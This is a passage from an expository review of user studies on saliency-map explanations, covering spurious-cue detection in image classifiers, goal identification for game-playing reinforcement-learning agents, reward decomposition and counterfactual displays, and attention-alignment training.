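A spurious cue in the image itself should be easier to find. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, planted three such cues in training images: a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes and a blurred background. Each cue appeared only with one label. To confirm that a model relied on a cue c that went with label j, they added c to images that the model had not labelled j, and computed

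score = share of these images that the model now labels j

The researchers called a model "spurious" if this score was above 0.85 for one of the cues, and "normal" if it was below 0.1 for all cues and labels. Then they used software to compare the maps for the two types of model.

| Maps compared | Result that would help a viewer | What the researchers found |
|---|---|---|
| Spurious model's map for an image with the cue, and an ideal map that marks only the cue | Similar | Methods detected visible cues such as the tag, but did less well with blur |
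| Both models' maps for ordinary images without the cue | Different | Differences too small to reveal an unknown cue conclusively |
| Both models' maps for images with the cue | Different | Normal models' maps could also suggest reliance on the cue |

Such measurements may not reflect how useful the maps are in practice, so Adebayo and colleagues also ran an experiment with 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model themselves. Participants rated on a scale from 1 to 5 whether they would recommend a model that recognises dog breeds. Different groups saw SmoothGrad maps, influential training images, scores for how much the model relied on named concepts such as stripes, or no explanation. The researchers told half the participants about possible spurious cues and left the others to find them.

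The concept scores were the only effective explanations, and they worked only when participants had been warned and the cue was visible.

Müller reads the same study more favourably in the review, citing it as evidence that maps help people detect bias, because participants with maps were less inclined to recommend a biased model and more inclined to recommend a normal one. Both readings can be right, since people may lower their rating of a biased model without rejecting it. A slightly lower rating is not enough for an inspector who has to decide whether a hospital may use the model.

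### Why it helps to know the cue

Even a perfectly faithful map can highlight a cue only if the image contains it. Suppose one X-ray in twenty has a hospital tag, and an inspector looks at the maps for ten X-rays picked at random. The chance that none of them has a tag is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60 per cent. An inspector who already suspects the tag can avoid this problem by picking an X-ray that has one.

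She would also compute the map for the right label. If the tag pushes the model towards "arthritis", the map for "arthritis" should highlight it, but the map for another label may not. Adebayo and colleagues therefore advise anyone testing for a visible cue to use images that contain the cue and to compute the map for the label associated with it.

She would also know how to interpret a bright corner, which another viewer might dismiss as noise. Blur is harder to recognise, even for someone looking at the right image, because the highlighting could equally mark an object in the background.

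But an inspector who expects to find a fault could reject a sound model, because a normal model's map may highlight the tag too. If she can run the model, she can test it more directly by adding the tag to other X-rays, as Adebayo and colleagues did. An overlay would be most valuable for finding cues that nobody has thought of, but the participants in their study failed to find such cues.

Overlays can help people notice a model's fault when the misleading cue is easy to see. In a well-known experiment, Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a classifier on photographs of wolves with snow in the background and huskies without it. Alqaraawi and colleagues report that people trusted the classifier less after seeing explanations that highlighted the snow. Viewers needed no warning to notice the snow because it was in every picture of a wolf, took up a definite region, and was obviously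 not part of the animal. Alqaraawi and colleagues doubt that the result would carry over to a more complex classifier with a less obvious bias.

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues that some explanations may be effective for detecting unknown spurious cues after all, and proposes a score for comparing how well explanation methods do this. Such a score can show that explanations of spurious and normal models differ, but it doesn't establish that a person would notice the difference and know which model to reject.

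The choice of method can also matter. Müller describes a study in which Grad-CAM helped people report whether a classifier relied on an artefact in its data, while people with Integrated Gradients did no better than chance. Maps were also more useful for confirming that a classifier relied on the artefact than for ruling it out. In interviews, professional developers said maps helped them find faults, but they tended to stop looking for others after finding an apparent fault in a few images.

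### Following a model into error

An overlay can make a wrong answer look well founded. *HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) studied this with nearly 1,000 participants and four types of explanation for classifiers of bird species or everyday objects. Two types were heatmaps, including Grad-CAM, and the other two matched parts of an image to example patches from the training data.

In the *agreement* task, participants saw one prediction with its explanation and rated how confident they were that the prediction was correct. They found 60 per cent of the explanations for wrong predictions convincing. In the *distinction* task, they saw four predictions for the same image, each with its own explanation, and had to pick the correct one. The researchers hid the class names so that participants had to use the explanations. In one such test, participants were right 40 per cent of the time,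 compared with 25 per cent for guessing. The explanations therefore contained some useful evidence, but much less than would justify people's confidence in them.

*On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) argues that fine-grained ratings of vague concepts are unreliable. This objection weakens the first result more than the second, which counts right and wrong choices. The 60 per cent figure also does not show how many of the wrong predictions people would have believed without any explanation.

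Studies with such a comparison suggest that overlays can make people worse at judging when an AI is right. Müller lists several in which saliency maps made people agree with an AI more often without making them more accurate. In one, people with maps became more likely to accept the AI's low-confidence answers and less likely to accept its high-confidence ones. Well-placed maps may even be riskier than poor ones. In another study, participants agreed with the AI whether or not it was right, as long as the highlighted region looked sensible.

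Highlighted words can have a similar effect. Lai and Tan asked people to identify fake reviews with a model's help. Alqaraawi and colleagues report that highlighting increased their trust in the model's predictions even when the words were chosen at random. Highlighting without the model's verdict improved people's accuracy slightly, but showing the verdict improved it much more. Experience with a system may undo some of this trust. Springer and Whittaker let people use a program that rated the emotional tone of their writing and highlighted the words it relied on. Users at first thought more highly of the program, but their opinion fell when they realised that it added up emotional words and ignored the context. The highlighting helped them notice this limitation, but only after they had used the program for a while.

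Domain experts can also get little help from saliency maps, or be misled by them. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5 per cent of the time on their own, 87.7 per cent with the AI's prediction, and 88.5 per cent when they also saw a SmoothGrad map. The gain from adding the map was not statistically significant, so nearly all of the measurable help came from the prediction. In another medical study, which Müller reviews, maps helped physicians find a disease when it was present but also led them to diagnose it in healthy patients.

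*An Exploratory Study* reports that in a 2023 trial by Jabbour and colleagues in the medical journal *JAMA*, clinicians became significantly less accurate when they worked with AI that had been deliberately biased, for instance against elderly or obese patients. Their medical knowledge was therefore not enough to protect them from the model's errors. To protect them, an overlay would have to make such a bias visible during an ordinary diagnosis, when the clinician has no particular reason to suspect one. The participants who failed to find the planted cues had no particular reason to suspect them either.

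### Where overlays helped

Overlays have nevertheless improved performance in several experiments with a proper comparison. The first row below comes from Alqaraawi and colleagues, and the others from Müller's review.

| Task | Participants | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predict whether a network will recognise an animal | People with a technical background | The same examples without maps | 60.7% correct instead of 55.1% |
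| Predict how a classifier will label two similar kinds of leaf | Novices | No maps | Better predictions |
| Learn to tell similar categories apart, with maps as feedback during practice | Novices | Practice without maps | Higher accuracy in a later test |
| Choose a chess move | Experienced players | No maps | One type of map helped, two did harm |
| Decide whether a disease is present | Physicians | No maps | Better when it was present, worse when it was not |

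The most encouraging results for non-specialists are about learning. A novice who cannot tell two leaves apart doesn't know which part to compare. A map from an accurate classifier can show her where to look, and she can then see the difference for herself. Chess players also benefit from knowing which squares matter, provided the map highlights the right number of them. The two harmful types of map highlighted too few squares or too many.

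In all these successes, the location of a feature is most of what the person needs to know. Maps work as a teaching aid only if the classifier is right, and they help people find faults only if the classifier relies on something visibly out of place, such as snow or a tag. Müller concludes that maps are valuable for detecting bias under such conditions but do not support human performance in general.

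Plain saliency maps did worse in 19 of the 25 studies that compared them with an extended version or another type of explanation. Many of these studies were designed to promote a new method, so the count probably exaggerates the gap. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* rates an experiment with 118 non-experts among the most rigorous in its field. Participants in that experiment understood a model better when they saw an altered image that the model would label differently than when they saw LIME or LRP maps.

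Maps can also be combined with information about what the model has recognised in the highlighted region. Some researchers add similar images from the training data, and others add scores for concepts such as stripes. Müller found six studies of such combinations, and in all six people did better than with the map alone. For the fox that a classifier keeps mislabelling, pictures of other animals it treats as similar might show that it is responding to fur colour, which a bright patch on the fox's face cannot show.

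## Whether overlays reveal which goal an agent pursues

Researchers have mostly used simple video games to test whether overlays help people understand what an agent is doing over a long series of moves. The result most favourable to overlays resembles the wolf and snow experiment, because the agent relied on something that visibly did not belong in the game.

### A planted cue in Breakout

Greydanus and colleagues wanted to know whether people could spot an agent that earns high scores for the wrong reasons. They trained two agents to copy the moves of an expert program that already played Breakout well, and added "hint pixels" to the top of each frame. For one agent, these pixels encoded the expert's most likely move, so the agent could copy it without using the rest of the screen. For the other, the pixels were random, so it had to learn from the ball, the paddle and the bricks. Both agents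 scored at least as well as human players, and the researchers could not tell them apart by watching them play.

Thirty-one students at Oregon State University watched a video of each agent and answered multiple-choice questions. Then they watched the same videos with saliency overlays and answered again.

| Which agent has the more robust strategy? | Plain video | Video with overlay |
|---|---|---|
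| The agent with random pixels (right answer) | 35.5% | 58.1% |
| The agent with useful hints | 48.4% | 25.8% |
| Can't tell | 16.1% | 16.1% |

The number of right answers rose from 11 to 18. Participants also named the visual information they thought each agent mainly used. For the agent with useful hints, 67.7 per cent named the ball after the plain video, and the same share named the hint pixels after the overlay. Several said they changed their minds about the agents because one agent attended mostly to "the green dots".

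Everyone saw the plain videos first, so some people may have changed their answers simply because they had a second look, or because being asked again made them doubt their first answer. The study had no comparison group that watched the plain videos twice, which would have shown how often this happens. Repetition probably does not explain the whole result, because at most a third of participants could have named the hint pixels before they saw the overlay, and two thirds named them afterwards.

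The larger problem is that both agents were trained to copy the expert and differed only in the cue they relied on. The experiment therefore suggests that an overlay can help people notice an obvious cue, but it did not test whether they could tell one goal from another.

Greydanus and colleagues came closer to identifying a goal themselves when they studied agents playing Ms. Pacman, a game in which the player eats dots in a maze while avoiding ghosts. Several partly trained agents kept running into ghosts, and the overlays highlighted the corridors but not the ghosts. This led them to check the reward function, and they found that an agent lost nothing when a ghost caught it. The overlays prompted a useful question, but the answer came from the reward function, which a non-specialist usually can't inspect.

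Specialists can also read too much into an overlay. In Pong, a simple tennis game, the agent often won with a shot that its opponent could not return. Greydanus and colleagues first thought that the agent lured its opponent to the bottom of the screen and then aimed for the top. But the overlay highlighted little besides the agent's own paddle, so they concluded that the agent had learned a precise series of moves that worked against this predictable opponent. The overlay does not cover the agent's memory, however, so the agent may still have used the ball's path. Finding out would require changing the game, as Atrey and colleagues did when they moved the tunnel in Breakout. In Pong, someone could make the opponent less predictable.

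### Predicting the next move

An overlay that revealed what an agent was after should also help people predict its next move. Iyer, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks*, tested this with maps that contain more information than those of Greydanus and colleagues. Their software recognises the objects on the screen, paints over one of them with the background colour, and records the change in the agent's estimate of future reward:

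w = Q(s, a) − Q(s₀, a)

Here s is the current screen, s₀ is the same screen without the object, and a is the chosen action. Q is the total reward that the agent's network predicts if the agent takes that action now. If removing a ghost raises Q from 10 to 14, the ghost has w = 10 − 14 = −4 and counts as bad for the agent. If removing a dot lowers Q from 10 to 9, the dot has w = 10 − 9 = 1 and counts as good. The maps used shading to distinguish good objects from bad ones. The scores of Greydanus and colleagues lose this distinction because squaring removes the sign.

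Forty people at the University of Pittsburgh watched clips of an agent playing Ms. Pacman, each of which stopped just before an important move. Half then saw three screenshots from the clip, and the other half saw the three corresponding maps. Over ten clips, people with maps predicted the move correctly 58.0 per cent of the time, and people with screenshots 56.5 per cent. The difference was not statistically significant.

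The comparison put the maps at a disadvantage because they replaced the screenshots instead of being overlaid on them. People with maps could not see the maze walls or clearly tell the objects apart. They still did as well as people with screenshots, which suggests that the shading made up for the missing detail, but the study cannot show whether a map overlaid on a screenshot would have been better than either alone.

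Whether screenshots or maps worked better depended on the clip. In one clip, the agent could turn left towards a cherry or continue down towards some dots, and it continued down. Among people with screenshots, 75 per cent predicted that it would turn left, and nearly all of them mentioned the cherry. The screenshot group had probably assumed that the agent valued what they would have valued themselves. Among people with maps, 60 per cent correctly predicted that it would continue down, where the dots were shaded dark. On another clip, the screenshot group did better.

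In a separate task, participants judged whether a set of maps belonged to the clip they had just seen. They were right 61 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Their accuracy rose from 56.5 per cent in the first half of the task to 65.5 per cent in the second, so more training might also have improved their predictions, as Iyer and colleagues suspect.

### Describing how an agent decides

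Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, asked people to describe what an agent was trying to achieve, which predicting a single move does not require. The 124 participants were students who were not majoring in computer science and had never taken an AI course. They watched the agent play a simple strategy game in which it had to attack one of four areas on a map at each decision point. It gained points for damaging or destroying enemies and lost points when it or its allies were harmed.

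All participants saw the map and the score. One group saw nothing else, a second also saw saliency maps, a third saw *reward bars*, and a fourth saw both. Reward bars require a special kind of agent. Most agents learn one estimate of future reward for each action. This agent learned a separate estimate for each of six kinds of reward, such as damage to an enemy fort or damage to a friendly one, and added them up:

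Q(s, a) = Q₁(s, a) + Q₂(s, a) + … + Q₆(s, a)

The display showed a bar for each part. An attack on an enemy fort might have a tall positive bar for destroying the fort and a small negative bar for harm to an ally.

After 14 decisions, participants described how the agent made its choices. The researchers scored the descriptions mainly on four basic concepts, such as that the agent tried to maximise its score. Only the group with both maps and bars scored significantly higher than the group with neither (p = 0.005). When Anderson and colleagues pooled the groups to test each display separately, people who saw bars scored higher than people who did not (p = 0.012). People who saw saliency maps also scored higher than people who did not, but the difference was not significant at the 0.05 level (p = 0.086), so the evidence that the maps contributed is weak.

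The two displays seem to have helped with different things. Of the 46 people who wrote that the agent tried to maximise its score, 36 had seen bars. Eight people noticed that the agent expected penalties for attacking allies even when it was attacking enemies, and all eight had seen bars. Fifteen people noticed that the agent behaved differently when it was close to dying, and ten of them had seen saliency maps. About half of participants had seen maps, so about seven or eight of these fifteen would have seen them even if the maps made no difference.

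The bars also had an advantage in this test because they display the points the agent expects to gain or lose, and the scoring gave credit for saying that the agent tries to maximise points. A person looking at a saliency map has to work out that aim.

Participants also predicted each attack before they saw the explanation for it. No group improved over the session. At three of the 14 decision points, the group with both displays made the worst predictions and the group with neither made the best. Some people with both displays tried to take everything into account and got confused. The group with both displays ran out of time 17 times, compared with 10 for the other three groups together. At one difficult decision point, everyone who had seen only bars was wrong. Anderson and colleagues think these people needed the maps to see how much the agent's own health mattered. An overlay can therefore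 fill a gap in another explanation, but it also gives people more to read.

### Identifying the goal

In *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (2025), Towers, Du and colleagues asked people which goal an agent was pursuing. "XRL" stands for explainable reinforcement learning, the study of how to explain agents that learn from rewards. The researchers trained four agents to play Ms. Pacman, each with its own reward function, so every question had a known right answer. In each question, participants saw an explanation of one agent's behaviour in one game situation and chose among the four goals.

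The study compared four kinds of explanation:

- a video of the agent's play from a similar situation during its training
- a text and a chart of the rewards the agent expects over the next 40 time steps
- a sentence describing the agent's next action
- a saliency map of the parts of the screen that most influence the next action

One hundred people from North America and the United Kingdom took part through an online recruiting service. Each answered four questions for every kind of explanation, giving 400 answers per kind.

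| Explanation | Right answers | People with at least three of four right | Average confidence, from 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video of a similar situation | 53.0% | 44 | 3.48 |
| Expected rewards | 34.9% | 9 | 2.94 |
| Description of the next action | 28.7% | 8 | 3.25 |
| Saliency map | 22.5% | 5 | 2.98 |
| Expected from guessing | 25% | 5 | |

The answers about saliency maps look like guesses. Each of the 100 participants answered four questions with four options each. If all of them had guessed, about 5 would have got at least three right and about 68 at least one. The actual numbers were 5 and 67. The average score of 22.5 per cent is slightly below the 25 per cent expected from guessing, but a gap of this size can easily arise by chance in 400 answers, so it does not show that the maps misled people.

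Towers and colleagues nevertheless see a pattern in the mistakes. For every agent, the most frequent answer was wrong.

| Agent's goal | Its reward | Most frequent answer with a saliency map |
|---|---|---|
| Eat dots | +1 for each dot | Eat energy pills and ghosts |
| Eat energy pills and ghosts | +1 for each energy pill or blue ghost | Survive |
| Survive | +0.5 for each time step alive | Eat energy pills and ghosts |
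| Lose a life | −0.5 for each time step alive | Eat dots |

They suggest that people and the network disagreed about which parts of the screen matter for a goal, and that a saliency map can work only if they agree. This is plausible, but the pattern alone is limited evidence for it, because if everyone had guessed, the most frequent answer would still have been wrong for all four agents about a third of the time (0.75⁴ ≈ 0.32). Viewers most clearly favored one answer for the agent that tried to lose a life, for which 37 of 100 answers were "eat dots" and no other goal received more than 25. They may simply have found it hard to believe that an agent would play to lose. If so, overlays would be least useful for detecting unexpected goals, which an inspector would most want to find.

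Some kinds of explanation worked well only for certain goals. When shown expected rewards, people recognised the agent that tried to lose a life 50.5 per cent of the time, because its rewards were the only negative ones, but they were close to chance on the other three agents. When given descriptions of the next action, they recognised the surviving agent 46.5 per cent of the time. That figure may overstate how well the descriptions worked, because participants chose "survive" far more often than any other answer, whichever agent they were judging. Only the videos produced results clearly better than chance for every goal, with accuracy ranging from 40.5 per cent for eating dots to 69.3 per cent for eating energy pills and ghosts.

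Participants were confident or very confident in 188 of their 400 answers about saliency maps, but only 23.9 per cent of those 188 were right, compared with 17.5 per cent of their unconfident answers. With descriptions of the next action, only 20.8 per cent of very confident answers were right. Confidence was a better guide to accuracy with the videos, where 31.2 per cent of unconfident answers and 60.3 per cent of very confident ones were right.

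Every participant saw all four kinds of explanation, and no group went without, so the only baseline is the 25 per cent expected from guessing. Participants might have scored above or below that with a plain screenshot, so the study cannot show whether adding a saliency map to a screenshot helps or harms. The comparison with the videos is also uneven, since a video shows many moves and a saliency map covers one.

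Towers and colleagues mention other limits. Some participants found the task or the explanations confusing, each kind of explanation was tested with only four questions, and the survey did not check whether people were still paying attention later on. The agents also sometimes made moves that did not serve their goals, which could have misled even a careful viewer. The study used one game and one saliency method, so another method might do better. It is still the most direct test of whether people can identify an agent's goal from a saliency map, and its participants were unable to do so.

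*GANterfactual-RL* (Huber, Demmler and colleagues, 2023) summarises an earlier experiment that made the fairer comparison, between the same scenes with and without overlays. In 2021, Huber and other colleagues showed people selected scenes of agents playing, some with saliency maps. People understood the agents' strategies no better with the maps than with the scenes alone, and participants reached only 37 per cent of the maximum score.

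### Why one move is weak evidence of a goal

Suppose the four agents each stand at the same junction in the maze, with a ghost to the left and a row of dots to the right. The agent that eats dots and the agent that tries to survive both have to avoid the ghost. The agent that eats pills and ghosts must avoid it too until it has eaten a pill. The fourth agent is trying to lose a life, so it has to reach the ghost. The ghost matters to the next move of all four agents, so a faithful overlay may highlight it every time. A viewer who understands the overlay perfectly would then still have to guess among four goals, with a 25 per cent chance of being right.

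Now suppose that she also learns the next move. If the agent goes left, it must be the one trying to lose a life. If it goes right, three goals remain, and she will be right a third of the time. Her average accuracy over the four agents is

(1 + 1/3 + 1/3 + 1/3) / 4 = 50%

More generally, if the four agents are equally likely and produce m different displays, her accuracy can be at most m/4. That limit is 25 per cent if all four produce the same display, 50 per cent if there are two displays, and 100 per cent only if all four differ. A longer video gives the agents more chances to act differently. For example, the dot-eater might go on to clear the corridors while the survivor stays in a safe corner.

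This would explain why the videos did best in the study by Towers and colleagues. It does not explain why descriptions of the next action led to only 28.7 per cent right answers. Either most situations in the study separated the goals less well than this junction, or people didn't work out what the move implied. Some evidence supports the second reason. People given these descriptions took longer over right answers than wrong ones, which Towers and colleagues attribute to the time needed to imagine how the action could serve each goal.

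Alshehri, Miller and Vered (2023), in *Explainable Goal Recognition*, give an example that shows how slowly moves can become informative. An agent walks across a grid towards one of three cells, and an observer has to work out which. They measure how strongly the moves so far favour goal g over goal g′ with a *weight of evidence*:

log [P(g | moves so far) / P(g′ | moves so far)]

The weight is zero when both goals are equally likely. The agent's first four moves lie on a best route to each of the three cells, so they favour none of them. The fifth move leads away from the first cell and gives the second cell a weight of 0.28 over the first. This weight grows to 0.85 by the eighth move. The second and third cells remain tied until the eighth move, which gives the second a weight of only 0.18 over the third.

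An overlay might work better than watching the agent in a case like this one. If the agent's output depended on the second cell and not on the other two, the overlay could highlight that cell from the first move. Greydanus and colleagues saw something similar in Space Invaders, where the player shoots at rows of aliens. They could not tell from the plain video whether the agent picked individual targets or fired at dense groups, but the overlay highlighted one particular alien before the agent shot it. Overlays are therefore most promising when the possible goals are in different places on the screen. They are much less promising when the goals differ in what the agent does with the same object, or when the highlighted object could also be an obstacle or a landmark. Shooting one alien is also a very short-term goal, and an agent pursuing points could choose the same target as one pursuing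 survival.

An overlay can also highlight the right object without showing how it matters. *Bridging the Gap* (Sreedharan, Soni and colleagues, 2020) tested this with a version of Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes a box to a target. Players first had to turn on a switch, but they weren't told this. Whenever they broke the rule, the game restarted and showed them an explanation. One group read which condition they had failed to meet. The other saw a saliency map, made with a variant of Greydanus and colleagues' method, in which the highlighted area always included the switch. Players took 44 seconds on average to solve the puzzle with the written explanation and 134 seconds with the saliency map.

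The participants were learning a rule of the game, not an agent's goal, and no group played without explanations. But the result is consistent with the difficulty of identifying goals from overlays, since the maps highlighted the switch but didn't show that it had to be on before the box would move.

### Showing what an agent values

An agent chooses actions by their total expected reward, which doesn't show how much each source of reward contributes. For example, a driving agent might expect a total of 8 from speeding up, with 7 for speed and 1 for keeping to the right-hand lane, or the reverse. A saliency map computed from the total explains the same 8 in either case. Reward bars show each part separately, so they are a more direct way to find out what an agent values.

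Septon, Huber and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents*, tested whether reward bars help people identify an agent's priorities. They did not use saliency maps again because laypeople find it hard to infer how the highlighted features affect an agent's decisions, and because maps computed after training may not accurately reflect how the agent decides. In the study, 127 people judged driving agents and 159 judged agents that played Pacman. For each pair of rewards, such as speed and lane changes, participants said which one the agent prioritized or whether it was indifferent. Some saw short videos of the agent, and others saw still images with reward bars.

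Bars improved people's answers in both games, and the benefit was large even when an agent's preferences were close together. For example, one driving agent received 8 points for speeding up and 5 for changing lanes. With bars, 44 to 55 per cent of participants recognised that speeding up was its top priority, depending on how the researchers had chosen the scenes. Without bars, only 18 to 26 per cent did, which is below the 33 per cent expected from guessing among the three answers.

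The Pacman result is less convincing because the reward function did not determine the right answers. A power pill was worth five times as much as a normal pill, but the maze contains so many normal pills that an agent trained with equal weights concentrated on them. Septon and colleagues therefore inferred each agent's preferences from its actions and its estimates of future reward. The bars display the same estimates, so participants who saw them could partly read off the answer. This problem was smaller for the driving agents, which had explicit reward settings. The Pacman agents also show why knowing an agent's reward function may not be enough to know what its behaviour works towards.

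Another approach is to show how a situation would have to change for the agent to act differently. Huber, Demmler and colleagues trained a program to alter a Pacman frame as little as possible so that the agent would choose another move. Suppose Pacman does not take the shortest path to a pill, and a viewer wonders whether the agent is avoiding a ghost or has failed to find the path. If the agent would take that path when the ghost is removed from the frame, it was probably avoiding the ghost.

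The study tested the method with three agents, which had learned to eat blue ghosts, to eat power pills, or to stay alive. Participants saw five situations for each agent and picked the objects they thought were most important to its strategy. People who saw altered frames scored 1.65 points out of 3 on average, compared with 0.8 for people who did not. This is the clearest improvement in strategy recognition that any of these studies found for an explanation method applied after training.

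The size of the gain is uncertain. The researchers recruited 30 people for each group, but excluded participants who never looked at the altered frames, gave nonsensical answers or finished too quickly. That left 23 people in the group with the new method and all 30 in the other group, which had no altered frames to ignore. The 23 may therefore have been more careful on average than the 30. Also, when the researchers showed the altered frames to the Pacman agents, the agents chose the intended move only 46 to 59 per cent of the time, so some frames probably gave people a wrong idea of what would change the agent's behaviour.

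*Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes* (Amitai, Septon and Amir, 2023) presents COViz, a method that compares two actions in the same situation. It shows what happens after the agent's chosen move alongside what would have happened over the next few steps if the agent had taken its second choice. Participants saw these videos, reward bars or both, and judged which rewards mattered more to each of three driving agents.

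| Display | Correct judgements in the first study (115 people) | Correct judgements in the second study (49 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Selected scenes only | 31% | Not tested |
| Two futures | 42% | 40% |
| Reward bars | 45% | 48% |
| Two futures and reward bars | 64% | 63% |

The combination did much better than either display alone, which makes sense because the bars show what the agent expects and the videos show what its choices lead to. But the comparison is not exact, because people who saw only bars got them for the chosen action, while people who saw the combination got them for both actions. In the second study, everyone used all three displays and always saw the combination last, when they had more practice. Even so, 53 per cent ranked the combination as their least favourite.

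The methods that gave better results in these studies depend on conditions that can be hard to meet. Reward bars work only if developers split the reward into parts before training and viewers understand those parts. Not every reward function divides into parts as clear as "speed" and "right-hand lane." Altered frames and alternative futures need software that can produce believable variations of the agent's surroundings, which is easier for a game than for a hospital.

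Researchers have begun to test explanations of more complicated behaviour. *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025) describes two small studies, with 20 and 21 participants, of explanations of how teams of agents behave. Summaries of how the agents worked together helped people answer questions about their coordination, but people showed little preference for the summaries over a flowchart for each agent. None of the agents in these experiments was built on a language model, so the results are only indirect evidence about systems that browse websites or write software. Overlays would also be harder to use on those systems, because an agent's goal may become clear only over thousands of tokens, each with its own map.

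### Choosing an agent for a purpose

Even people who recognise what an agent is doing may not know whether it suits their needs. After the task with the altered frames, Huber, Demmler and colleagues asked participants which of two Pacman agents they would like to play for them, first to score more points and then to survive longer. People who had seen altered frames understood the agents' strategies better than people who had not, but chose no better. Saliency maps did not improve such choices in the 2021 experiment either.

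The researchers think participants lacked knowledge of the game rather than of the agents. Blue ghosts are worth so many points that an aggressive agent can outscore one that survives longer, but people often assume that the agent that survives longer will score more. A participant could therefore correctly recognise that one agent hunts ghosts and another avoids them, and still choose the wrong one to score points.

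## Correcting a model by marking where it should look

People can also use an overlay to instruct a model. A person marks what the overlay should have highlighted, and developers retrain the model until the overlay matches the marks. This is called *attention alignment*, and it appeals to people without technical training because pointing needs no special vocabulary. Someone who sees colour on a bicycle instead of on its rider can draw a line around the rider.

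*A Typology for Exploring the Mitigation of Shortcut Behavior* (Friedrich, Stammer and colleagues, 2022) describes the process as a loop. Software selects an example and shows the model's answer with an explanation, a person corrects the answer, the explanation or both, and the next round of training uses the corrections. Ordinary labels can correct a model only when its answer is wrong, but marks can also correct it when a right answer depends on a spurious cue.

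### Turning a mark into training

Training lowers a *loss*, a number that measures how badly the model is doing. Attention alignment adds a second term to it:

L = L_pred + λ · dist(M, M′)

L_pred is the prediction error, M is the model's overlay and M′ is the region the person marked. The function dist measures the mismatch between M and M′, for example as the average absolute difference per cell. The weight λ sets how much the mismatch counts.

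Suppose an image has four cells and the person marks only the first, so M′ = (1, 0, 0, 0). The model's overlay is M = (0.9, 0.1, 0.6, 0), which gives a mismatch of (0.1 + 0.1 + 0.6 + 0) / 4 = 0.2. With a prediction error of 0.30 and λ = 0.5, the loss is 0.30 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.40. A second version of the model has a slightly higher prediction error, 0.32, but its overlay is (0.9, 0.1, 0.1, 0), with a mismatch of 0.075. Its loss is lower, about 0.36, so training moves the model toward this version. If the developer set λ to 0.1 instead, the person's mark would have less effect on the loss, and the first version would have the lower loss, 0.32 compared with about 0.33.

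An older variant, from *Right for the Right Reasons* (2017), uses marks for what the model should ignore. In simplified form, its second term is

λ · Σᵢ Aᵢ (∂ log p / ∂xᵢ)²

where Aᵢ is 1 for pixels marked as irrelevant and 0 elsewhere, and p is the model's probability for a label. The term grows when small changes to an irrelevant pixel would change the prediction. *Training Machine Learning Models by Regularizing their Explanations* (2018) explains why it does not instead demand large gradients on relevant pixels: nobody knows in advance how large they should be, and for a confident model they should often be small.

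Friedrich and colleagues compared both kinds of correction using images with a planted cue, such as a coloured square in the corner. They trained the models on images with the cue and, for digits and clothing, tested them on images without it.

| Correction | Accuracy on digits | Accuracy on clothing | Accuracy on skin images |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.9% | 58.3% | 88.4% |
| Penalty for the wrong region, gradient maps | 98.8% | 89.4% | 88.1% |
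| Penalty for the wrong region, Grad-CAM maps | 97.4% | 78.6% | 88.4% |
| Reward for the right region, Grad-CAM maps | 96.6% | 58.2% | 87.7% |
| None needed, model trained without the cue | 98.8% | 89.1% | (not available) |

Marking what a model should ignore worked on both planted cues, while marking what it should use worked for the digits but did nothing for the clothing, because a model can respond to the right region and still use the corner. Friedrich and colleagues point out that people tend to find the wrong region easier to name than the right one.

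On the skin images, the corrections improved the maps but not the accuracy. The maps were scored on how much they focused on the wrong region. The Grad-CAM penalty lowered this score from 35.2 per cent to 0.9 on Grad-CAM maps, but only from 63.6 to 34.7 on LIME maps of the same model. As with attention trained to hide a cue, a corrected overlay is weak evidence that the model itself has been corrected.

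### Right answers and reasonable attention

In *Aligning Eyes between Humans and Deep Neural Network through Interactive Attention Alignment*, Gao, Sun and colleagues (2022) tested alignment on a classifier that labelled people in photographs as men or women. Such classifiers often rely on nearby objects, like kitchenware or snowboards. The researchers collected 5,000 photographs and used 3,500 for training, 750 for correction and 750 for the final test.

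One annotator did all the marking. For each of the 750 correction images, the annotator judged whether the highlighted area contained the details needed to classify the person and whether it contained unnecessary ones. Attention counted as reasonable only if the area contained the needed details and no unnecessary ones. Combining this judgment with whether the prediction was correct gave four groups of images. The annotator then drew a mask for each of the 295 images with a wrong prediction, unreasonable attention or both.

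The loss treats these faulty groups separately. For each group g, it adds

w_g · L_pred + (1 − w_g) · dist(M, M′)

to the ordinary training loss, where M is a Grad-CAM map rescaled to run from 0 to 1. A developer can set w_g low for images with a right answer and unreasonable attention, because their predictions need no correction.

Gao and colleagues retrained the same model in four ways. Three university recruits judged by majority vote whether the attention on each test image was reasonable, and seven others rated its quality. They first watched a 15-minute video and took a short quiz.

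| Images whose masks entered the training | Masks | Accuracy | Reasonable attention | Rated quality, 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 82.1% | 45.2% | 2.82 |
| Wrong predictions | 119 | 82.5% | 72.4% | 3.68 |
| Unreasonable attention | 232 | 81.9% | 79.5% | 3.81 |
| Either fault | 295 | 82.9% | 81.6% | 3.97 |

A few hundred masks therefore changed the overlays greatly but hardly changed the answers. The best version was right on 622 test images and the baseline on 616, which was not a significant difference. Marks helped accuracy more when examples were scarce. In a separate test, they raised a standard performance score by 7.7 per cent with one training image per class and by 1.9 per cent with 50.

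The retrained model's mistakes also became harder to spot. The number of wrong predictions with reasonable attention rose from 33 to 94, while the number with unreasonable attention fell from 101 to 34. The share of wrong answers with a reasonable-looking overlay therefore rose from about a quarter to almost three quarters. Reasonable attention also became a poorer sign of a right answer, as the accuracy of predictions with reasonable attention fell from 90 to 85 per cent. This is a drawback for users who check overlays to decide when to rely on a model, and the overall accuracy figure does not reflect it.

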